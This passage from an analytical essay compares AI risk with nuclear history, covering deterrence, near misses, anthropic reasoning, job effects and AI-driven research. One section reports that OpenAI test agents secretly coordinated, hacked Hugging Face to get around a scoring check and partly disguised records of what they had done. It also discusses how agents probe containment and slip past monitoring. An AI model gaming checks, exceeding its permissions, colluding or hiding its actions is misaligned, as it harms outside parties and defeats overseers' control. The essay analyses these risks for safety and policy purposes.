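Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project has to be carried out before the feared event, based on what spies report about the rival's computers. If AI's value is continuous, the spies would have no clear threshold to look for. A government could act too early and attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait until it was too late to prevent what it feared.

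The closest nuclear precedents are attacks on unfinished programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the strikes on Iran. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this even though China was far weaker, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that would not strike a weak rival then may not be willing to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed one now. Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but the best-known one, Stuxnet, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed Iran's work without ending it. A delay might be enough if the two sides were close together, although the rival could do the same in return.

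### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should instead work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. They object that nonproliferation is brittle. If the main defence is to keep dangerous models scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

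They also expect the controls to grow. Chip export controls seem modest to them, but they think that to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps access to closed ones, license new releases and possibly limit where researchers can travel. The nuclear system did not need rebuilding every few years once it existed, whereas new digital technologies would keep raising the same questions. They reasonably ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop adding controls.

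Their alternatives include extending bug bounties to hospitals and power grids, tracking dangerous biological materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Klyman and Piliero would add rules about behaviour, which can last even when the technology spreads. They cite an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how warships manoeuvred near each other without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require governments to give notice of large training runs. But such promises are harder to enforce than to make. In another of their examples, China and the United States pledged in 2015 not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking, but within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

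Resilience suits cyberattacks better than engineered diseases. A hospital that restores its files from a backup has largely recovered, but nobody can bring back the people a pandemic kills. For diseases, even Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals depend partly on chokepoints, since DNA screening works by controlling an input that attackers need. Hendrycks and colleagues also approve of DNA screening. It happens after the AI has given its advice, so it can stop an attacker whichever model they used, and it would still work if models became cheaper to train. It has to cover every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

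The two approaches can also work together, since a delay gives defenders time. If a software company gets a new model four months before criminals do, it can use the model to find flaws in its software and release fixes. A hospital that installs the fixes within a month is then safe from attacks that use those flaws, but one that takes a year would be exposed for about eight months even if the company released them on the first day. The delay would be much more useful if governments helped slower hospitals install fixes sooner.

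## What it shows that nuclear war has not happened

People feared nuclear war for decades and it never came, so those who argue from false alarms conclude that the fear was exaggerated.

Some of the old forecasts were certainly too gloomy. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, said that unless governments agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty. But no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945.

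Snow did make his forecast conditional on the superpowers signing no agreement on tests, the arms race speeding up and several more countries building bombs. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, and by 1970 only one more country, China, had tested a bomb. But the arms race went on, so his conditions held well enough for the forecast to count as a failure.

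He thought it was statistically certain that if enough countries had enough weapons, some would go off "through accident, or folly, or madness". Any risk that stays above zero does make an explosion certain in the long run, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. An explosion within ten years is 95 per cent likely only if the risk is about 26 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of an explosion takes 69 years to reach 50 per cent.

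### Seventy-seven years

At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet test of August 1949. If the risk of nuclear war is r each year, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years is (1 − r)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war | Chance of a war within an 80-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 1% | 46% | 55% |
| 2% | 21% | 80% |
| 26%, as Snow's forecast implies | about one in ten billion | almost 100% |

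The long peace is overwhelming evidence against Snow's figure, but much weaker evidence about the other figures. It favours a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one, even though at 1 per cent a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. Someone who initially thought 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent equally likely would now give them probabilities of 58, 29 and 13 per cent, and their expected yearly risk would fall from 1 to 0.6 per cent. The peace would have to last until about 2280 to favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by 20 to 1.

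The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, which is clearly false. A risk of 1 per cent a year for 77 years gives the same overall chance of war as a 54 per cent risk in October 1962 and no risk at any other time. Either history is equally consistent with the absence of nuclear war, but only the first would be a reason to worry now. To tell them apart, we need to know how close people came to war and when.

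### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The destroyers' crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what such charges would mean, but the message apparently never reached the submarine's crew, who were short of air, exhausted by the heat and out of contact with their commanders.

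The historian Svetlana Savranskaya collected the submariners' testimony in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that war might already have started and ordering his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board and helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners have disputed Orlov's story. Arkhipov placed the danger slightly later, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and dazzling the men on the tower.

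On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new satellites. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

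Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks the popular claim that Petrov saved the world is too simple. Petrov could not launch anything, and the officers above him would have looked for confirmation from ground radar, which had nothing to detect. But relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

The third case is an accident in January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One opened its parachute and went through most of the steps towards detonation, as if the crew had released it on purpose. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion, and that a short circuit as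 the aircraft broke up could easily have closed it. An explosion would have been the kind of accident that Snow had predicted a month before the crash, though it would not have been a war.

### Luck or safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the records of the American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous technologies. The first is that a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents with training, discipline and backup systems. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, is that failures in a complicated system eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory fitted better, and that luck had mattered more than most people realised.

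One of Sagan's examples is from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin it was miswired, so pilots heard the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. The alarm was supposed to protect the weapons, which is why Sagan doubts that adding safeguards always makes a system safer.

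Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, examined more than thirty reported close calls in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) and concluded that the world had not come nearly as close to nuclear war as people say. He found that leaders were cautious, second checks exposed false alarms, and the weapons' safety devices worked.

Both descriptions fit Goldsboro, since one safety device stopped the explosion and the others failed. Suppose that a bomb has four independent barriers and that each holds nine times out of ten. The chance that all four fail is one in 10,000, and the chance that exactly three fail is less than half a per cent. An engineer who sees three fail in one crash should therefore suspect that the barriers are weaker than expected or that one event can defeat several at once, as when a flood disables both pumps at a reactor. The last barrier's success should give little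 reassurance.

People can just as easily make too much of near misses. The forum thread *nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, said she would have given many near misses about a 25 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. She noticed that the combined risk was implausibly high and began to doubt her estimates. Her guest, the philosopher Toby Ord, agreed that such large numbers suggest a mistake.

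Her doubt was sensible. If there were ten independent near misses and each had a 25 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving them all would be 6 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be 60 per cent. The absence of war is therefore more than ten times as likely under the lower figure, which makes it much stronger evidence than the count of years provided. But even at 5 per cent each, ten near misses give a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war, so people who feared one were hardly hysterical.

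### Estimating the yearly risk

People close to events have disagreed widely about how likely nuclear war was. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought it was nearer one in 100.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three did, which makes the rate of crises 2 per cent a year. He then guessed that such a crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and that the use of one has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives between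 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses, for which he had almost no data, and the estimate leaves out every other way that a war could start.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied another way a nuclear war could start, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They combined records of past American false alarms with assumptions about how often leaders would believe one. Their 90 per cent range for the yearly risk is about 0.02 to 7 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without such a war is less than half a per cent, so the fact that none has happened is good evidence against the top of that range.

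Carl Lundgren (2013) reviewed the historical incidents and estimated that nuclear war had been more likely than not over the previous 66 years, or a little over 1 per cent likely per year. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveyed experts and forecasters with excellent records on other questions for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The typical expert gave about a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, while the forecasters gave about 1 per cent. Those answers imply yearly risks of roughly 0.2 and 0.05 per cent.

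None of these methods can settle the matter. They all rely on judgement at the most important step, because the Cuban missile crisis is the only crisis of its kind and there has been no nuclear war to learn from. Still, most of the estimates fall between a few hundredths of a per cent and 1 per cent a year, and 77 years without nuclear war would not be surprising anywhere in that range.

### The anthropic shadow

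The calculations so far have treated the absence of nuclear war as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers think that observation selection makes it weaker, since nobody would be left to notice a war that had killed everyone. Survivors are like a fisherman whose net has wide holes, who can't conclude that the sea has no small fish just because he never catches any. Sandberg also uses this example in *Observer selection effects*.

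In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated how large the effect could be, focusing mainly on natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and Q the chance that people survive it. The chance that survivors find such a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking (P) and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, it strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 it never struck. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study history, only 50, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past, but the true chance was 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that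 history is no guide to the likelihood of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Cold Button Issues' blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to predictions of doom in general, including those about AI, and concludes that the failure of past predictions shouldn't comfort us.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A record of few past catastrophes may understate the danger that survivors faced, but their survival is itself evidence that the danger was low. Thomas (2024) shows in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that these two effects cancel out.

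Suppose we don't know whether P is 50 per cent or 10 per cent on the 1,000 planets. If it is 50 per cent, 500 of them have living people and no catastrophe in their past, compared with 900 if it is 10 per cent. People who find no catastrophe in their past should therefore favour the lower risk by 900 to 500, or 1.8 to 1. Someone watching a single planet from a safe distance would have a 50 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first case and a 90 per cent chance in the second, which is also 1.8 to 1. The chance that a catastrophe would have killed the observers therefore doesn't change how strongly its absence favours the lower risk.

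Thomas makes the same point with a man called Jack, whose ancestors lived through a series of eruptions that could have killed everyone, and a Martian called Jill, whose ancestors were never in danger. Both have read the same history of the Earth, so it would be strange if Jill could learn from it that eruptions are rare and Jack could not, merely because he would be dead if things had gone differently. One contributor to *nuclear war anthropics* in effect accepts this strange result, arguing that a family in Washington learns less from the absence of nuclear war than one in New Zealand does. But the two families have the same evidence and could discuss it with each other.

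### Rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The answer could still depend on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give extra weight to possible worlds with more observers, because you were more likely to exist in one of those. These rules often give different estimates of how long humanity will last, and each has consequences that many people find absurd.

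They agree about the Cold War in the example that *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through. The post supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that both were equally likely to begin with. Under self-sampling, the starting probability of the dangerous version is 50 per cent. Under self-indication it is about 44 per cent, since dangerous worlds tend to contain fewer people. But once people find themselves alive afterwards, both rules give 90 to 1 in favour of the safer version. The rules can disagree only when the possibilities that remain have different populations, and every world that survived has the same population in this example. (The odds are much longer than two to one because the post compares two extreme risks.)

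The shadow does return under one combination of assumptions: there really are thousands of planets like ours, all of them face the same risk, and you reason as a random pick from only those people who live after the dangerous period. If P is 50 per cent, 500 of the 550 surviving planets (91 per cent) have no catastrophe in their past. If P is 10 per cent, 900 of 910 (99 per cent) have none, so finding no catastrophe favours the lower risk by only 1.1 to 1. But if the pool also includes an equal number of people on each planet who lived before the danger, the ratio rises to about 1.5 to 1. An effect that depends this heavily on who counts as an observer is a poor basis for correcting an estimate of nuclear risk or a count of feared technologies that turned out to be harmless.

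### A war that most people survive

Observation selection matters even less for nuclear war, because a war between the superpowers would probably have left many people alive. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* suggests comparing the population after a war with today's population, and that ratio can replace Q in the formula. If P is 50 per cent and a war would have left 80 per cent of today's population, 44 per cent of the people looking back would find a war in their past. That falls to 9 per cent only if the war would have left a tenth of today's population.

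This also rules out using selection to defend Galef's 25 per cent chance of war per near miss. With ten near misses at those odds, 94 per cent of possible histories would include a nuclear war. If such a war halved the later population, 89 per cent of the people looking back would have one in their past. Even if it left only a tenth of the population, 63 per cent would. We have no nuclear war in our past, so the simplest explanation is that the average near miss was less dangerous than she assumed. Another contributor to the thread objects that survivors would be too busy to discuss philosophy, and guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in the question. That would strengthen the selection effect, but only if people who have never thought about the question don't count as observers of history, which is hard to believe.

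### Low risk, prevention or luck

A feared disaster may fail to happen because it was never likely, because somebody prevented it, or because of luck. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the evidence suggests different ones for why nuclear war has not started through deliberate attack, accident or misunderstanding.

The risk of a deliberate attack seems to have been low for most of the period. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. None of the countries they were fighting in could have retaliated in kind, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation for their restraint. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of it to a taboo that developed after Hiroshima. This evidence fits Mueller's view that people exaggerated the danger,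 but it covers only nuclear wars that someone starts deliberately.

Y2K came only once, but accidents with nuclear weapons happened often enough to compare the years before and after a precaution. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents with American weapons from 1950 to 1980, nearly all of them by the end of 1968. Many involved aircraft. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the Air Force then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. Missiles were also replacing bombers, so the policy change doesn't explain the whole drop in accidents, but a drop that sharp is very unlikely to be luck.

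Luck is the best explanation when the outcome depended on something no one had arranged. Four Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes were near Cuba, and Arkhipov happened to be on the one whose captain lost his temper. Petrov's case is more mixed, because he had good judgement and a system of checks above him, but another officer might have passed the warning on as real. A useful test is to imagine changing a detail that nobody controlled, such as who was on duty, and ask whether the safeguards would still have held. The answer can't be exact, but they would probably have held in most of the false alarms in Tertrais's study and might well have failed at Goldsboro.

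These explanations have different implications for AI. If nuclear war was always unlikely because a handful of leaders did not want one, that is reassuring about AI only if the danger from AI also depends on a few cautious people. Snow was right that the number of actors matters. If each of 100 independent groups has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is almost 10 per cent a year, so a level of individual caution that was adequate with two superpowers would be far from adequate.

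If prevention is why nuclear war has not happened, its absence is no reason to ignore people who warn about AI. Nuclear safeguards improved partly because people survived accidents and investigated them. AI developers could learn in the same way from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, if their mistakes stay small enough to recover from while they learn.

If luck helped prevent nuclear war, the absence of disaster so far is a poor reason to continue as before. What stopped an AI incident then matters more than how much damage it did. It is reassuring if a safeguard stopped an attack, but if the attack ended because an employee happened to look at the right screen, it is a warning even if it did no harm. Sagan could draw this distinction because the American military had kept detailed records and, decades later, let historians read them. The equivalent records for most AI incidents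 belong to the companies whose systems caused them, so outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard or luck stopped an incident unless those companies share the records.

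## What advanced AI could do that these technologies could not

OpenAI shared its records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and outside researchers used them to study how the agents had behaved. Their findings are relevant to the most common objection to historical comparisons, that AI can act on its own. People also object that AI could replace the workers whose judgement helped societies absorb earlier inventions, and that it can help build better AI. By Hesse's test, such a difference matters only if it removes something that caused the old outcome, so it may weaken one lesson from history without affecting the others.

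### Agents that attacked a company nobody wanted to harm

Here, a system acts on its own if it chooses steps that nobody specified and tries others when those fail. Warheads and reactors do neither. The Morris worm spread without its maker's help, but it could only follow the steps he had programmed.

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

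Researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the researchers concluded that they could already produce answers. The agents expected the scoring to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they broke into another company to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check in place.

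Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes OpenAI's own finding that agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent.

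The agents also cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some tried to learn something useful to the rest by running experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. They tried to disguise the records of what they had done, and partly succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, though always on a small scale.

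METR's evidence is much better than a press release, but it has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why a model did something.

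At most about 6 per cent of the agents joined in, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. That rate would be reassuring for a single agent, but it is less so for a large number of them. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of a closed environment, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent for ten agents and 50 per cent for 700. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

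### The case that OpenAI was careless

Many security specialists blame OpenAI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, points out that the company had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and argues that it had also set up its containment badly. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She thinks OpenAI's account suited the company because a story about models too capable to contain also advertises them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that stories about machines going rogue distract from the real problem.

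Klonick wrote a month before METR published its findings, but much of what came out later supports her. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and that the company didn't know its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack. Hugging Face had announced the break-in by then. Stephen Casper of MIT told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

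Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and says that the agents were coordinating because OpenAI had instructed them to. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that OpenAI meant to keep them apart. According to Forlini, OpenAI does train its agents to work together, so their tendency to coordinate has an ordinary explanation, but nobody asked them to coordinate in this case. Higgins is right that METR did not assess how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so METR's report can't show that competent engineers would have failed to contain the agents.

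The two explanations are compatible, because bad security explains why the agents got out but not why they tried to. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that, after a series of incidents since July, critics have blamed lapses by the companies, while others have worried that agents could pursue aims of their own.

An AI agent may also search for weak points in its containment, which the steam in a damaged reactor cannot do. Steam presses equally on strong and weak parts of the building, so engineers can calculate the highest pressure and build walls to withstand it. An agent's developers have to find every gap that the agent might find, and tests with last year's models may miss gaps that this year's models can use.

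This weakens the reassurance that comes from human motives. Few people want to hurt anyone, which is partly why bomb recipes did not produce a wave of bombings, and states with skilled hackers have held back partly because they fear retaliation. No one involved in the July test wanted to attack Hugging Face, and the agents were trying to avoid failing a test, which retaliation would not have affected. If an agent can cause an attack while pursuing a harmless goal, the number of attacks no longer depends only on the number of people with bad intentions.

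Other lessons from these technologies still apply. An AI agent trying to create a new disease would still need a laboratory. And if better containment would have stopped the agents in July, companies may be able to deal with this problem as they dealt with Windows worms. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a tool people can keep under control. But that control would depend on people working to maintain it, and Klonick observes that most existing and proposed rules do not apply to models that a company runs internally.

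Klonick objects to the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch would have been little use in July because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. The reporting requirement looks more valuable, and Klonick would add independent audits of containment and liability for harm to outsiders.

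### General-purpose and revolutionary technologies

The history of electricity suggests that AI will spread slowly and that people whose jobs disappear will find others. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually behave this way and thinks AI is becoming one, but adds that it might also be a revolutionary technology. If AI ultimately replaced human labour in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

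Technologies differ in how much they change people's role in the economy. Electricity changed how factories worked, but people still ran them. Farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, changed what most people did all day and let far more of them live in one place, which led to cities and states. Industrialization changed most people's work again. In 1800 roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed, and fewer than one in fifty do now.

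Workers who left farming could do other work that tractors could not. Such work has been available after every wave of mechanisation so far, although, as the hand-loom weavers found, it did not always come soon enough or pay as well. AI that could do most kinds of work, including new kinds that people invented, would leave displaced workers without this alternative. This seriously weakens the inference from past mechanisation that displaced workers will find other jobs, but only for AI that can do most of what people do, not for a narrower system such as one that drafts letters.

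Even then, people might keep some kinds of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses the economist Alex Imas's suggestion that people will spend more of their money on things they value because a human provides them, such as live performance. The reply argues that this probably won't be enough. Television and film have largely replaced live entertainment, and their market is at least 20 times as large as theatre's. Theatre has survived, but the difference in size shows that many people will give up the human version for a cheap alternative.

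Two precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are too few to show how an AI revolution would go. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrialisation took more than a century to transform even the countries that began it. Garfinkel's distinction does not imply that AI would be faster, so it does not rebut the argument from slow diffusion. But a slow change can still be much larger than any that electricity caused.

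### Young workers and a 19 per cent gap

If AI were already replacing human labour in general, jobs should be disappearing in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such job losses in the records of ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

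They found no widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Older workers show no comparable gap.

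A 19 per cent gap between two groups of occupations can arise without any overall loss of jobs. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten who would have joined the first group join the second instead. The first then employs 90 and the second 110, a gap of 18 per cent, although everybody still has a job. In the ADP records, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2 per cent while every older group grew, so the young did suffer overall, but by much less than 19 per cent.

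AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. It also found that companies are less willing to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, presumably because beginners are harder to train at a distance. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions other studies that found similar losses among young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, but they also date the start to 2022, and ChatGPT was available only in the last month of that year.

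The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the increase. This is good evidence that something else has hurt young workers in general, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates, since the two groups could be losing jobs for different reasons.

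Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for remote work and interest rates and when they exclude technology firms. They add that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

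The evidence is consistent with a general-purpose technology that has begun to change entry-level hiring in some professions. It does not show a revolutionary technology, Garfinkel's second category, which should eventually affect experienced workers too. The case for that category would be much stronger if the gap had opened for people in their forties.

### Who would do the adapting

AI might take over the kind of mental work that programmers, insurers, police and judges did to help societies adapt to the internet, which could make adapting to AI faster. An AI system that finds and repairs software flaws is useful to a hospital that cannot hire enough engineers, and a regulator could use AI to read far more inspection reports. Institutions are unlikely to stay as they are while AI improves, though people who expect AI to overwhelm them often assume they will.

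People checking advanced AI would depend on the technology they were checking. The METR investigators, for example, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and too little time to analyze them all themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". A second AI reviewer would not help much if it were a copy of the first, because both would probably miss the same things.

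The hiring figures point to a slower way for this to go wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace what people learn in formal education while making what they learn through experience more valuable. If so, a firm can save money by keeping its senior staff and hiring fewer juniors. But senior auditors and engineers start as juniors, so a profession that stopped training juniors in 2026 would have too few people able to judge an AI system's work in 2040. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor.

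Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will become a larger part of human work, which would be an orderly way to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the history of chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. The paper says that by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is special because speed matters so much, and that in some other tasks, such as forecasting events, people are already close to the best performance possible. Both may be right about different jobs. A society that relies on human supervisors would need to know which jobs still benefit from supervision. Chess players could find out by counting wins, which a ministry or a court can't do.

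This difference weakens the argument from adaptation more than the argument from false alarms. Past societies adapted to new technologies by using human judgement, which those technologies left intact. Cars, for example, made many people worse off but did not impair anyone's ability to draft traffic laws.

### A chain reaction in research

An AI system can write code, suggest experiments and analyse results for the people who build its successor, whereas a reactor cannot design a better reactor. If the successor is better at this work, the next round of research may go faster still.

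Whether this matters depends on k, which in a nuclear chain reaction is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In research, k can stand for the amount of further progress that one unit of progress makes possible. One unit yields k more, those yield k², and the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.5 doubles the original progress, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.99 multiplies it by 100. If k is above 1, the total has no limit. With a k of 1.1, it passes 1,000 within 50 rounds and keeps growing until something stops it.

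The result is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Even an extraordinarily good forecast, one that estimated k to within 10 per cent, might not be enough to tell a tenfold gain from an unlimited one. This is partly why informed people disagree so much about AI.

Something always stops a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram had split when the explosion blew the rest apart. AI research could run short of chips, electricity or new ideas, and any of these shortages would lower k. But the bomb's reaction released enough energy to destroy the city before it stopped, so a limit on AI progress is reassuring only if it comes early enough to prevent serious harm.

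The time between rounds also matters. Operators can run a reactor with k almost exactly at 1 because slightly less than 1 per cent of the neutrons appear after a delay of seconds. Without that delay, the power could rise too quickly for anyone to respond. Training a large model and running experiments take weeks or months, which gives companies a similar delay, but research that needed fewer experiments would shorten it.

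Earlier technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, but neither process led to runaway improvement. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If ideas about AI become harder to find in the same way, better AI tools may do little more than keep progress at its present speed. But people had to do the thinking in those earlier cases, and the supply of researchers grew slowly, whereas a company can add AI researchers as quickly as it can obtain chips to run them on.

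### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure warrants some caution.

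Even taken at face value, the 26 per cent figure implies a modest acceleration. If that share of the work took no human time at all, the same staff could do about 35 per cent more research. To double their output, AI would have to do half the work. More research also may not bring equally faster progress, because a project may have to wait for computing power or may lead nowhere.

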